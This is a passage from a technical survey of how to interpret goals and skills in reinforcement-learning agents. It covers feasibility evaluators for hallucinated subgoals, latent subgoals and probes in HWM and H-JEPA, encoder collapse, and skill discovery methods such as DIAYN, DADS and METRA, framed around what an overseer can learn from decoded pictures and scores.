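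A picture of a red puck at the edge of the table can be clear even when the goal is infeasible, and a viewer can only tell by comparing it with the actual puck. The split vector solves this problem for facts that hold throughout an episode, because it takes them from the first frame. It does not help when the robot does something irreversible partway through and then sets another goal.

### States that never occur, and states that are out of reach

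Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied that situation. They call anything a model proposes for an agent to reach, or predicts that it will reach, a target. Every target $g$ comes with a test that determines whether a given state counts as reaching it. If $D_\pi(s, g)$ is the number of steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s$ to the target, the target is feasible within $\tau$ steps when

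$$P\left(D_\pi(s, g) \leq \tau\right) > 0$$

Feasibility in this sense depends on where the agent is and on how it behaves, as well as on the target.

Zhao and colleagues built a small grid world, SwordShieldMonster, in which they could compute the correct answer for every target. The agent moves one square at a time through a field with randomly placed lava, which ends the episode. It has to pick up a sword and a shield, in either order, and then go to a monster. If it arrives with both items, it gets a reward. Otherwise, the episode ends without a reward. The agent can never drop an item.

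Suppose the agent has just picked up the sword, and the shield is still on the far side of the grid. A target that shows the agent standing next to the shield and holding the sword is reachable if there is a path between the lava squares.

Other targets can't be reached from any starting point. The model may draw a grid with no agent, which anyone would recognise as a mistake. It may also draw the agent on a square with lava on every side. That picture has all the right parts in a legal format, so a viewer would have to check the neighbouring squares to see that the agent couldn't have got there.

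The model may also propose a state in which the agent has the shield but no sword. The agent can't reach this state now, because it already has the sword and cannot get rid of it. But the state is an ordinary one in the game, and the agent may well have been in it during an earlier episode, when it found the shield first, so the picture could match a recorded frame exactly. To recognize the problem, a viewer would need to know what the agent is carrying and that it can't put anything down. Better image quality would not help, because nothing in the image is wrong.

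Such targets do damage because many planners estimate how much reward would follow from being in the target state and credit it to any plan that passes through that state. If the agent never reaches that state, the plan is credited for something that will not happen. In one of the paper's examples, the agent already has both items, but its plan to reach the monster passes through a state in which it has neither.

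### An evaluator that counts steps

Zhao and colleagues don't try to stop the model from proposing infeasible targets. They think such errors inevitably accompany a model's ability to generalise, so they add a second network, the feasibility evaluator, to reject bad targets afterwards. It learns from the agent's recorded steps without changing the agent's own networks. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate of the distance to a target:

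$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

The estimate for $s'$ is 0 if $s'$ reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it.

If the target is the square next to the shield, the estimate settles at 1 for the square before it, 2 for the square before that, and so on back along the path. But if the target is a state without the sword and the agent has the sword, no recorded step reaches the target, so the other estimates have no 0 to build on. Each update sets a state's estimate higher than the next state's, so the estimates grow without limit. The evaluator thus learns that the target is infeasible, even though nobody has labelled it as such.

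The evaluator outputs a histogram of the number of steps needed to reach a target, with a probability for one step, two steps and so on. A single average would hide the difference between a target that is always eight steps away and one that the agent sometimes reaches in two steps and sometimes never reaches. In the experiments, the histogram had 16 bins and the last covered everything from 16 steps to never, so it couldn't distinguish a target 30 steps away from an impossible one.

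The choice of training targets mattered as much as the update rule. Relabelling usually draws targets from the same episode, so the evaluator trains mostly on targets the agent reached. Zhao and colleagues took half of their targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes in the same grid, and a quarter from the model that proposes targets. The targets from other episodes cover the cases with the sword. If the agent found the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, pairing states from the two gives the evaluator an unreachable target. The model's proposals cover the grids with no agent, which never occur in experience.

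### Eight experiments

Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to three agents. Skipper generates a set of candidate states, links them into a map with estimated distances, and heads for the first state on the best route. LEAP searches for a single chain of subgoals that ends at the task's goal, so one infeasible subgoal ruins the whole plan. Dyna predicts which state would follow an action and updates its estimates of future reward from that predicted step, without setting subgoals. The evaluator treats the predicted state as a target and cancels the update if the probability of reaching it in one step is below 5%.

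In a second grid world, RandDistShift, the agent only has to cross the lava to a goal. It has no items to collect, so every infeasible target is one that could never occur. Skipper and LEAP were trained on 50 fixed grids and then tested on 80 new ones with four densities of lava. In the last two experiments, the agent had no planner and walked at random, and a target counted as reached if the agent came within one step of it.

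| Agent | Grid world | Result with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | SwordShieldMonster, 12 × 12 | Smaller errors about both kinds of infeasible target, fewer infeasible subgoals chosen, more success in new grids |
| LEAP | SwordShieldMonster, 8 × 8 | Fewer infeasible subgoals in its plans, more success in new grids |
| Skipper | RandDistShift | Fewer impossible subgoals chosen, more success in new grids, although Skipper already did well without it |
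| LEAP | RandDistShift | Far fewer impossible subgoals, and a larger gain in success than in SwordShieldMonster |
| Dyna | SwordShieldMonster | More accurate estimates of future reward, better results on the training grids |
| Dyna | RandDistShift | The same, with a significant improvement over plain Dyna |
| Random walk | SwordShieldMonster | Smaller errors for reachable, impossible and out-of-reach targets |
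| Random walk | RandDistShift | Estimates converged towards the correct answers |

Each result averages 20 training runs. Zhao and colleagues present nearly all the results as curves, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. They do give error rates for the model that proposes targets for Skipper. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the states it proposed could never occur, and about 5% could not be reached from the agent's current state.

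Even a combined rate of 8% can cause problems, because a planner chooses among many proposals at once. Zhao (2025) reports in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that Skipper normally keeps 12 candidates, and the experiment in SwordShieldMonster used 24. If the errors were independent, at least one of 24 candidates would be infeasible about 86% of the time. The planner then looks for the candidate that appears most valuable, and an infeasible one can appear to offer a shortcut that no real state offers.

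Skipper and LEAP already estimated distances to their subgoals before they had the evaluator. They based those estimates on targets they had experienced, and the estimates often made infeasible subgoals look attractive. An overseer therefore shouldn't take an agent's estimate that a goal is close as a sign that the goal is feasible.

The evaluator's training data affected which errors it caught. With Skipper in SwordShieldMonster, where most of the difficulty comes from the items, Zhao and colleagues got the best results in new grids by leaving out generated targets and using more targets from other episodes. In RandDistShift, more generated targets worked best. LEAP, however, did best in SwordShieldMonster with more generated targets. They suggest this was probably because the mixture improved its estimates for subgoals it could reach. Some of LEAP's gain may therefore come from better distance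 estimates in general rather than from rejecting bad goals.

### Reading the picture and the score together

A plausible image of a goal shows that the decoder can draw it, and perhaps that something similar occurred in training. To judge whether the agent can reach the goal, a viewer also needs to know the agent's current state and which of its actions it can undo. Both are easy to find out in SwordShieldMonster, since a person can see from the current grid that the agent has the sword. They would be much harder to find out for a robot that has run down its battery or pushed something off the table and out of view.

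An absurd image is just as poor a guide to whether a goal is feasible. Zhao and colleagues show that a target representing several states is infeasible only if all of those states are infeasible. In their random-walk experiments, a target could include up to five states, the one in the picture and its immediate neighbours. The picture could show the agent somewhere it could never be, yet the agent could still succeed by moving to a neighbouring square that was easy to reach. A goal in Director can also correspond to many states.

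An absurd or impossible picture also doesn't show what the agent will do. A policy outputs an action for any vector it receives. If the goal shows a red puck at the left edge and the table has only a blue puck, a viewer might expect the robot to push the blue puck to the left edge, since that should bring the latent vectors closer together. That would be a reasonable guess about a competent robot, but it would probably have been wrong about plain RIG, which practised on goals like this and then did no better than a random policy, even on the test goals people gave it.

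The evaluator doesn't fill this gap, because it estimates how long the agent will take to reach a goal, not what it will do on the way. The estimate also applies only to the agent's current policy. A low probability of arrival can mean that the goal is impossible, that it is more than 15 steps away, or that the agent hasn't yet learned how to reach it. The difference matters when deciding whether to worry about a goal, because the agent may learn to reach it with more training.

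An infeasible goal can still be useful. In Director, what the worker does while pursuing a goal can help the manager even if the worker can't reach that goal. Skipper and LEAP do worse with infeasible goals because they plan as though they will reach them. Zhao and colleagues list Director among the agents that might benefit from rejecting unreachable goals and drawing new ones, but they did not test this. Rejection might well remove some goals that lead to useful behavior.

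### From grids to camera images

In the grid worlds, checking whether the agent has reached a target is trivial because two states are either identical or not. Two camera frames of the same scene are almost never identical, and neither are their latent vectors, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. That decision partly determines which goals are feasible. With a generous limit, the blue puck at the left edge might count as reaching the red-puck goal, while with a strict one, even a photograph the robot took a minute ago might count as out of reach.

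Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when they attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images and plans in latent vectors. They measured the distance between latent states, allowing for how much the numbers usually vary. They also required the agent's predictions of reward and future value to be similar in both states, and needed separate limits for the different comparisons. The estimated distances roughly matched the number of steps between frames in the recordings, which was the strongest check they had without access to the true states.

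On a set of Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience, the evaluator barely improved performance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that DreamerV2's latent code was still changing for much of the training, which left the evaluator little time to adapt. This is plausible, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs and the explanation remains untested. They also don't report how many imagined states in Atari were infeasible, so the evaluator may have had few errors to catch.

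A latent code can also leave out the fact that makes a goal infeasible. If the sword were a few pixels in the corner of a camera image, an encoder might drop it. States with and without the sword would then get nearly the same vector, and the evaluator would have no basis for telling them apart. The decoded picture would probably also omit the sword or draw it at random, so the picture and the score would be unreliable in the same cases. The grid-world experiments don't test this case, because the evaluator had complete information.

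The coloured pucks would make a good intermediate test. Researchers can read the colour of the puck on the table from the simulator, and any sampled goal with a clearly different colour is infeasible, so they could score the evaluator's rejections without computing every path. They could attach the evaluator to plain RIG, count how often it rejects goals of the wrong colour and accepts reachable ones, and then shrink the coloured patch until the encoder starts to miss it. They could also test targets that become unreachable during an episode by letting the robot push the puck into a hole from which it can't retrieve it, then checking whether the evaluator stops accepting goals with the puck on the table.

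## H-JEPA: subgoals in spaces that were never trained to produce pictures

Director and RIG learned their latent codes partly by reconstructing camera images, so both came with a decoder that could turn a goal into a picture. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no such decoder. It learns to predict in a learned representation space instead of reconstructing pixels, as *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains. Some robot planners now set their subgoals in such spaces, so anyone who wants to see the subgoals has to build a tool for that after training.

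### Predicting vectors instead of frames

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup in front of a window, and leaves are moving outside. A world model that reconstructs frames loses accuracy for every leaf it misplaces, so training pushes it to represent the leaves. A JEPA encodes the current frame and the next one as latent vectors, and its predictor uses the first vector and the robot's action to predict the second. If the encoder omits the leaves from both vectors, they don't add to the prediction error.

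This freedom also allows a useless solution. An encoder that gives every frame the same vector makes prediction trivially easy, a failure known as collapse. Designers therefore add a second term to the training loss. In the hierarchical JEPA discussed below, each level minimises

$$\lVert F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $F$ is the predictor, $a_t$ the action and $Z$ a batch of latent vectors. SIGReg is small when the vectors in the batch spread out like a bell curve in every direction, so identical vectors score badly. Neither term compares anything with a camera image. Training never checks whether a person, or another network, could recover the frame from its vector.

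### HWM: one space for every subgoal

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes HWM, a planner that uses two world models with the same encoder. The short-horizon model predicts the effect of individual movements. The long-horizon model predicts the effect of a whole stretch of movement, summarised in a short latent vector called a macro-action. The planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the encoded goal photograph and takes the first latent vector on the predicted route as its subgoal. It then searches for individual movements that should bring the arm to that subgoal. Because both models predict vectors in the same code, the planner can compare their predictions directly.

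In one test, HWM controlled a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, given only an image of the desired result and the arm's pose in that image. The arm has to go to the cup first, which can take it further from the goal. A planner with the same short-horizon model but no subgoals took greedy shortcuts and failed in all 50 trials. HWM succeeded in 35 of 50 (70%).

These trials covered ten arrangements of start and goal, with five attempts at each. Attempts at the same arrangement nearly always ended the same way. HWM succeeded at least four times out of five in seven arrangements, and at most once in the other three. The gap between HWM and the planner without subgoals is still clear, but the 70% success rate mostly reflects which arrangements HWM could handle.

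A further experiment tested whether the missing subgoal explained the failures. The researchers gave the simpler planner an image of the arm grasping the object as an intermediate goal, and its success rate rose from 0% to 80% with both the cup and a box. The short-horizon model could evidently predict the necessary movements once it had the right target. An overseer might want to intervene in the same way, since a person chose the subgoal and the arm's behaviour changed accordingly. The intervention required an encoder but no decoder, so people can put goals into a latent space even if they cannot read the goals already there.

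### H-JEPA: a separate space for each level

HWM measures progress in the same space at both levels, so a distant subgoal is as detailed as the next movement. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own encoder, predictor and latent space. The level-1 encoder turns a frame into a vector, and each higher encoder turns the vector from the level below into a new one. In the simulated tasks, one prediction covers 5 time steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. All levels train together, and training pushes each one to keep the information it can predict over its own time span.

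One of the test tasks, Visual AntMaze, puts a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A three-level planner starts by encoding the current observation and the user's goal image at every level. At the beginning of an episode, it then works downwards:

1. Level 3 searches for five macro-actions, covering 100 time steps, whose predicted outcome lies closest to the goal in level 3's space. Its prediction for step 20 becomes the subgoal for level 2.
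2. Level 2 searches for two shorter macro-actions that should reach this subgoal, and passes its prediction for step 10 down to level 1.
3. Level 1 searches for ten sets of joint torques that should reach the level-2 subgoal. The robot carries them out, and the planner starts again from the new observation.

Level 1 makes its predictions in its own space but receives a subgoal in level 2's space. It therefore encodes its prediction one level up before comparing the two:

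$$\min_{a} \left\lVert E^{(2)}\!\left(\hat{z}^{(1)}\right) - \hat{z}^{(2)} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{z}^{(1)}$ is the level-1 prediction for step 10 under the candidate torques $a$, $E^{(2)}$ is the level-2 encoder, and $\hat{z}^{(2)}$ is the subgoal. Level 2 compares its predictions with level 3's subgoal in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to four levels on 50 tasks in each of four environments. In FourRoom, a dot navigates four rooms while another dot moves independently. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs.

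| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| FourRoom | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Push-T | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline on Push-T to its short episodes, which left little usable training data for the deeper models.

In the ant maze, both the subgoals and the separate spaces contributed to H-JEPA's success. A three-level version of HWM with one shared space succeeded only a little over half as often as H-JEPA. When the three-level H-JEPA planned without subgoals and only measured its distance to the final goal in level 3's space, it succeeded 22% of the time. Distances in level 1's space are almost the same everywhere except close to the goal, so they give the planner little guidance. In the higher spaces, the distance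 grows smoothly along the corridors. The region that counts as close to the goal is also wider, so more states nearly satisfy a high-level subgoal.

### Who proposes the subgoals

The final goal in these experiments is always an image that the user supplies. H-JEPA chooses only the subgoals, picking those it predicts will be on a good route to that image. Unlike Director, it has no task reward or novelty bonus, so an overseer can more easily find out why it picked a subgoal. They can rerun the search to see which alternatives the planner rejected and how close to the goal it predicted each would end. This explanation is less reliable when the predictions are inaccurate.

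In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs that this is a real limitation. H-JEPA normally improves its candidate plans through repeated small adjustments that lower the predicted distance to the goal. Li and colleagues kept the trained world models but replaced this search with networks that propose a set of candidates at once, and the world model selects the best. These networks also learn to stay near recorded actions. On Push-T, the original search reached a smaller predicted distance than a learned proposer (16.9 against 73.7) but succeeded in fewer episodes (42% against 48%). Its actions also strayed further from the demonstrations. The model may therefore be wrong about a subgoal it rates highly. With learned proposers, the explanation for a subgoal also has to include what people or scripts did in the recordings.

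In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) removed the user's image as well. They trained a network on successful demonstrations of Push-T to predict the latent vector 25 steps ahead, and used each prediction as the next subgoal. The best version succeeded 82% of the time from random starting positions. The user now sets the final goal only indirectly, by deciding which demonstrations count as successful, and an overseer has no goal image to check the subgoals against.

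### What the probes found at each level

Zhang and colleagues read H-JEPA's latent spaces with probes and decoders. They trained and froze the world model first, so neither tool could influence what it represented. They then encoded a separate set of frames and trained probes at every level to predict known properties, such as the ant's position. Their error measure divides the squared error by the property's variance, so a perfect probe scores 0 and one that always guesses the average scores about 1.

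In four-level models, the errors for the agent's position stayed low at every level, both for the ant and for the dot in FourRoom. The errors for the ant's body state, which includes its joint angles and how fast the joints move, rose from level to level, as did those for the position of FourRoom's other dot, the distractor. Zhang and colleagues present the four-level errors as a graph without stating the values, so the direction of these trends is clearer than their size. Level 1 also receives the ant's body state directly as an input, so it is unsurprising that a probe can recover it there, and its gradual loss at higher levels is more informative.

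The distractor shows why this happens. It moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. Level 1 predicts 5 steps at a time, and only about one in seven of its predictions spans a jump. A 40-step prediction at level 4 spans more than one jump on average, so level 4 can rarely predict where the distractor will be, and training favours an encoder that drops it. The ant's legs swing back and forth several times faster than its position changes, by a factor of 8.3 in one typical episode.

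Higher levels don't always simplify in this way. In Push-T, Cube and a set of real robot videos, the fastest and slowest properties changed at similar rates, with ratios between 1.2 and 1.6, and level 2 kept roughly what level 1 had kept. An overseer therefore can't assume that a high-level subgoal is about broad properties such as location, and has to probe each trained model separately. Each probe also detects only the property it was trained to detect. The doors in FourRoom open and close at random between episodes and determine which routes exist, but Zhang and colleagues probed only for the positions of the two dots. The planner's 96% success rate is indirect evidence that its subgoals reflect which doors are open.

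### Why a missing property can't be part of a subgoal

Suppose level 1 describes the ant with two numbers, its position and a leg angle, and the level-2 encoder keeps only the position. Level 1 considers two plans, one ending at $(0.6, 0.9)$ and the other at $(0.6, 0.1)$. Both become 0.6 in level 2's space. If the subgoal there is 0.7, both plans have a squared distance of 0.01. Any other subgoal would also produce a tie, so no subgoal in that space can make the planner prefer one leg angle to the other for its own sake.

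This conclusion rules something out for every subgoal the level could ever set, which a decoded picture of a single subgoal cannot do. It also applies to the user's goal. If someone supplies an image of the ant crouching at the end of a corridor, and level 3 has discarded information about the legs, the planner will aim for the end of the corridor regardless of the ant's posture. The user would get no warning that part of the request had been ignored. This did no harm in the AntMaze tests, because success depended only on location.

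The argument holds only if the property is completely absent, and a high probe error doesn't quite establish that. The probes are small networks, and a larger one might recover more. Zhang and colleagues also trained them on encoded frames, not on the predicted vectors that the planner compares.

Conversely, a low probe error doesn't show that a property matters much to the planner. Suppose level 2 kept the leg angle but shrank it to a tenth of its size, so that the two plans ended at $(0.6, 0.09)$ and $(0.6, 0.01)$. A probe could recover the angle perfectly by multiplying the second number by ten, but the angle would contribute only a hundredth as much to the squared distance as before, so the planner would practically ignore it. SIGReg makes such cases less likely by pushing the vectors to spread out equally in every direction, but it doesn't rule them out. An engineer can check more directly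 by changing one property in a set of recorded states and measuring how far the level-2 vector moves.

A robot can still harm something that its subgoals leave out. Zhang and colleagues give other agents as an example of content that moves unpredictably, which is the kind of content the higher levels of their navigation models drop. If level 2 of a household robot left out people walking around, it could not set a subgoal of reaching a particular person, but it also could not distinguish a route that avoids people from one that runs into them. Level 1 might still represent the people, but its planner scores its predictions in level 2's space, so this information would not affect a plan's score. Designers would have to add a separate guardrail to the planner's objective.

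### Pictures from a decoder trained afterwards

The H-JEPA decoders are small networks that generate a frame from a single latent vector. Zhang and colleagues trained one for each level by minimising the squared difference between the generated and recorded pixels. As with the probes, they trained the decoders on encoded frames, not the planner's predictions.

If several training frames share the same latent vector, the decoder output with the lowest expected squared error is their average. When the vector specifies an ant's position but not where its legs are, the average shows a sharp body with smeared legs, and a dot that could be anywhere in four rooms almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues' decoded frames fit this account. The ant's legs become less distinct at higher levels, and FourRoom's distractor fades while the agent stays visible. In these cases, a viewer can treat blur as a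 sign that the vector lacks information.

The decoder can also draw things that are missing from the vector. Visual AntMaze has the same background in every episode, so a decoder can learn during its own training which walls surround each position. It could then draw the walls correctly from a vector that contains only the ant's position. Zhang and colleagues write that the higher-level vectors retain the layout of the maze as well as the ant's position, but a decoded image can't establish this when the layout never changes. Decoding frames from mazes with different layouts would be a better test.

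The training loss affects how a decoder draws an uncertain object. For the robot arm, the HWM researchers trained their decoder on absolute differences between pixels, a loss that is minimised by predicting the median colour. If a small cup covers a given pixel in fewer than half of the frames that share a vector, the median there is the colour of the table. The viewer would then see an empty table, without even a smear where the cup might be. This is less likely to matter for HWM than for H-JEPA, because HWM's encoder keeps separate features for each patch of the image, so the decoder has less to fill in.

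Blur can also come from giving HWM's macro-actions fewer dimensions, which made its predictions noisier. The blurrier pictures often still showed whether the gripper touched something and which way it was moving, which was enough for planning. With more than about four dimensions, the high-level planner could set subgoals that lay on a valid route but required movements the low-level planner couldn't find, so a sharper picture doesn't necessarily mean a more useful subgoal.

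In FF-JEPA, Masip and colleagues describe a common failure in which the decoded subgoal looks correct but the agent drifts away from it. They suspect that the agent starts too far from where the subgoal places it. Other failures seem to occur when the subgoal is poor or doesn't include the agent.

The decoded plans for real robot videos are harder still to judge. Zhang and colleagues used DROID, a collection of recordings in which people operate robot arms by remote control. They could not run their plans on a robot, so they scored each plan by comparing its gripper path with the recorded one. A score of 100% is a perfect match, 0% is as good as not moving, and negative scores are worse. They decoded the plans for all 16 test clips, including one that scored 0%. Even there, the pictures show the gripper moving down towards the object. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the plan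 contained some information about where the object was, which is plausible. But someone who saw only the pictures could easily mistake this plan for a good one, even though it scored no better than not moving.

### The encoder that kept the room and dropped the robot

H-JEPA initially failed completely on DROID. The simulated tasks each have a fixed background, but every DROID episode has its own room, lighting and objects. Within a clip, the room stays the same and is easy to predict, while the arm can be predicted only from its actions, and not always then. An encoder can satisfy the training loss by giving each clip a single vector that identifies its room, since the predictor then achieves zero error by copying its input. SIGReg doesn't penalize this solution, because the vectors vary widely from one clip to another. Zhang and colleagues call this slow-feature collapse and prove that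 no penalty on the overall distribution of single vectors can exclude it.

They prevent it with an inverse-dynamics loss. An extra network $I$ looks at two consecutive latent vectors and tries to work out the action between them:

$$\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

If both vectors encode only the room, they are identical and carry no information about the action, so the loss stays high. The encoder has to represent how the arm moves to lower it. In one comparison, a model trained without this loss ended with a path score of −81%, while models trained with it reached about 31%. At most 1.6% of the variation in the collapsed models' vectors occurred within episodes, compared with 12% in the healthy models. Replacing the actions with those from another episode changed the collapsed models' predictions by less than 5% and the healthy models' predictions by 28%.

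A decoder trained on a collapsed encoder could still produce convincing pictures. The vector identifies the room, so the decoder can learn to draw the right table, window and lighting, which make up most of the pixels. It would draw the arm wherever it usually is in that room, or as a faint smear. Zhang and colleagues don't report decoding a collapsed encoder, so this is a prediction from how the two networks train. If it is right, the decoded goal would look like the user's photograph of the room even though the vector contained nothing about what the robot should do there. Every position of the arm would match the goal equally well, so the planner could not rank one movement above another.

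Comparing the decoded image with the original frame, by eye or by average pixel error, could miss this. A better check is to decode two frames from the same clip with the arm in different places. If the pictures are the same, the vectors don't distinguish between the positions. Ranking recorded frames by closeness to the goal vector, as an engineer could do with Director's replay buffer, would also expose a collapsed encoder, because frames from the whole clip would be nearly tied.

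This remedy can make the model leave out other things. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues discuss, Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on images with three dots, one stationary, one moved by the actions and one moving at random. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, a probe located the stationary dot with an error of 0.066, but its error for the dot moved by the actions was 0.277, no better than the chance level of 0.235. With the loss, the error for the dot moved by the actions fell to 0.035, but the error for the stationary dot rose to 0.272. A robot trained in a similar way might have subgoals that specify its arm's position precisely but contain nothing about a vase next to it, although a decoder that had seen the room before could still draw the vase.

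## Skill vectors: DIAYN, METRA and forward-backward representations

Director, RIG and H-JEPA set goals that describe states, whereas a skill vector selects a way of behaving. For example, a skill vector might make a four-legged robot walk east. A decoder could draw the robot at any point along its path, but the robot keeps walking past that point, so no single picture shows what the vector specifies. To read the vector, a person has to find out which behavior training rewarded when the robot was given that vector, or watch what the robot does with it.

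Researchers usually produce skill vectors through unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent practises with randomly chosen vectors and gets no task reward. A person or a manager later selects the vectors that help with a task. The reward formula used during practice comes closest to defining a skill vector, and a reader can learn much more from some formulas than from others. DIAYN's formula ensures only that the skills differ. METRA's gives each vector a direction on a learned map. A forward-backward representation lets a reader turn a vector back into a reward.

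### DIAYN: skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which learns a fixed number of skills. It picks one at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. At every step, a classifier looks at the current state and guesses which skill the agent is using. The agent receives the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

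where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill $z$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With 50 equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.02, so the second term contributes about 3.91. If the classifier is 90% sure of the correct skill, the first term is about −0.11 and the reward is about 3.8. If the classifier does no better than chance, the reward is 0. The policy and the classifier help each other, since the policy learns to visit states that give the skill away.

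The vector is only a label. Skill 17 is no more similar to skill 18 than to skill 40, and if training had swapped two behaviours' numbers, every reward would have been the same.

The formula also limits how much the agent gains by making its skills more different. Suppose a simulated ant stands still in two skills, with one leg bent at 30 degrees in the first and 31 degrees in the second. A classifier that receives exact joint angles can separate them almost perfectly, so both skills earn nearly 3.91 per step. Walking to opposite ends of the room would earn no more. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as DIAYN's main weakness, because neural networks easily detect tiny numerical differences.

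Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills need not differ meaningfully. To push the skills apart, they also reward the policy for acting as randomly as possible. If random movements make the ant's leg wobble by several degrees, the classifier will confuse the two standing skills, so they have to become more different to keep their reward. The difference then has to be larger than the noise, but a person still might not care about it.

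DIAYN found many skills that people can recognise. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk in various curves, though no skill made it walk in a straight line. People had to watch the skills to describe them, because the formula doesn't specify which number stands for a flip.

Scoring the skills on known tasks gives a rougher description. Eysenbach and colleagues ran each skill and computed the reward it would have earned on a standard benchmark. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, skills that hopped for the whole episode and skills that stood still both scored at least 1,000. The score was enough to tell these skills from ones that fell over at once, but not to tell hopping from standing still.

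The classifier can also help a reader interpret a skill. An engineer could rank recorded states by the probability that the classifier gives to skill 17. The top of the list would show what distinguishes the skill from the others, but could omit much of what the agent does when using it. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent starts in a hallway that leads to a large room, and the skills overlap in the hallway and separate in the room. The hallway would therefore rank low for every skill, although the agent passes through it whichever skill it uses. If the agent knocked something over in the hallway, the ranking would probably not show it.

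The classifier can also be used to find the skill that best matches a demonstration. Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a sequence of states and chose the skill with the highest combined probability. In 600 tests on simple control problems, imitation tended to be closer when the classifier's score was higher, and they suggest that a user could decline to run a low-scoring skill when safety is important. The demonstrations came from another training run of the same algorithm, so they were probably easier to match than a person's would be. In a separate test, the cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand.

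### DADS: plotting where each skill goes

Watching every skill is feasible with 50 of them, but not with a continuous skill space, in which every combination of numbers is a different skill. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, designed DADS for such spaces. DADS trains a network to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the skill $z$, and gives the agent the reward

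$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

where $z_1$ to $z_L$ are other, randomly chosen skills. The reward is high if the network expected this next state from the current skill but not from the others. If the state was ten times as probable under the current skill as under the average of the others, the reward is about 2.3. The agent therefore learns skills that are predictable as well as distinct.

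A reader can explore a continuous skill space by sampling a hundred or so vectors, running each from the same starting point, and plotting the robot's path as seen from above, coloured by vector. If the colours change smoothly from one path to the next, the reader can use neighbouring vectors to guess what an untested one does, then check by running a few vectors in between.

Plotting traces of sampled skills works best when the vectors have very few numbers. If the vector is a direction in a plane, 150 evenly spaced samples are only 2.4 degrees apart. If it has dozens of numbers, almost every possible vector is far from all the samples. A trace also shows only the quantities the viewer chose to plot, so two skills can produce the same path even if the agent walks upright in one and drags a leg in the other.

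The prediction network lets an engineer draw expected traces without running the robot. DADS also uses it to plan for a new task by simulating sequences of skills. It chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward, runs the first skill for a number of steps, then plans again. An overseer could record the predicted path along with the chosen vector. But the network could predict poorly if a skill starts in a state unlike those it trained on. Sharma and colleagues developed DADS partly to address this problem in learned models.

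### METRA: directions on a learned map

In METRA, a reader does not need to watch each skill separately. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, train an encoder $\phi$ that gives every state a position in a small latent space. The skill vector is a direction in this space, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction:

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \leq 1$$

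The constraint applies to any two states that are one step apart. Without it, the encoder could raise the reward just by increasing the distances between states on the map.

Suppose the skill is $z = (1, 0)$, and one step takes the robot from $\phi(s) = (2.0, 1.0)$ to $\phi(s') = (2.6, 1.7)$. The change in $\phi$ is $(0.6, 0.7)$, which has a length of about 0.92, so the constraint holds. The reward is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.6$. A change of $(0, 1)$ would give a reward of 0, and a change of $(1, 0)$ would give the maximum of 1. The rewards for a whole episode add up to the total change in $\phi$ in the direction of $z$. If $\phi$ starts at $(0, 0)$ and ends at $(40, 3)$, the total is 40.

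Reading $z$ therefore depends on knowing what $\phi$ measures. Park and colleagues trained versions with two latent numbers for the ant, which receives joint readings, and for a humanoid that receives only camera images. They plotted $\phi$ along the robots' paths and found that it tracked each robot's position on the floor. Someone who knows this can read $(1, 0)$ as "keep moving across the floor in one fixed direction", and can read every other direction of $z$ in the same way.

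They still have to find out which way $(1, 0)$ points. The reward depends only on how the movement in $\phi$ lines up with $z$, so rotating both by the same angle would leave every reward unchanged. The same vector could therefore mean north after one training run and west after another. Comparing $\phi$ with a few known positions shows which direction it means.

The constraint explains why $\phi$ tends to measure position. It applies to single steps, so two states that are $k$ steps apart can be at most $k$ apart on the map. An ant can change its leg pose in a few steps, but it may need hundreds to cross the floor. With only two numbers, the encoder can spread states out furthest by using both for position. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data along the directions in which it varies most, and prove the two equivalent under simplifying assumptions.

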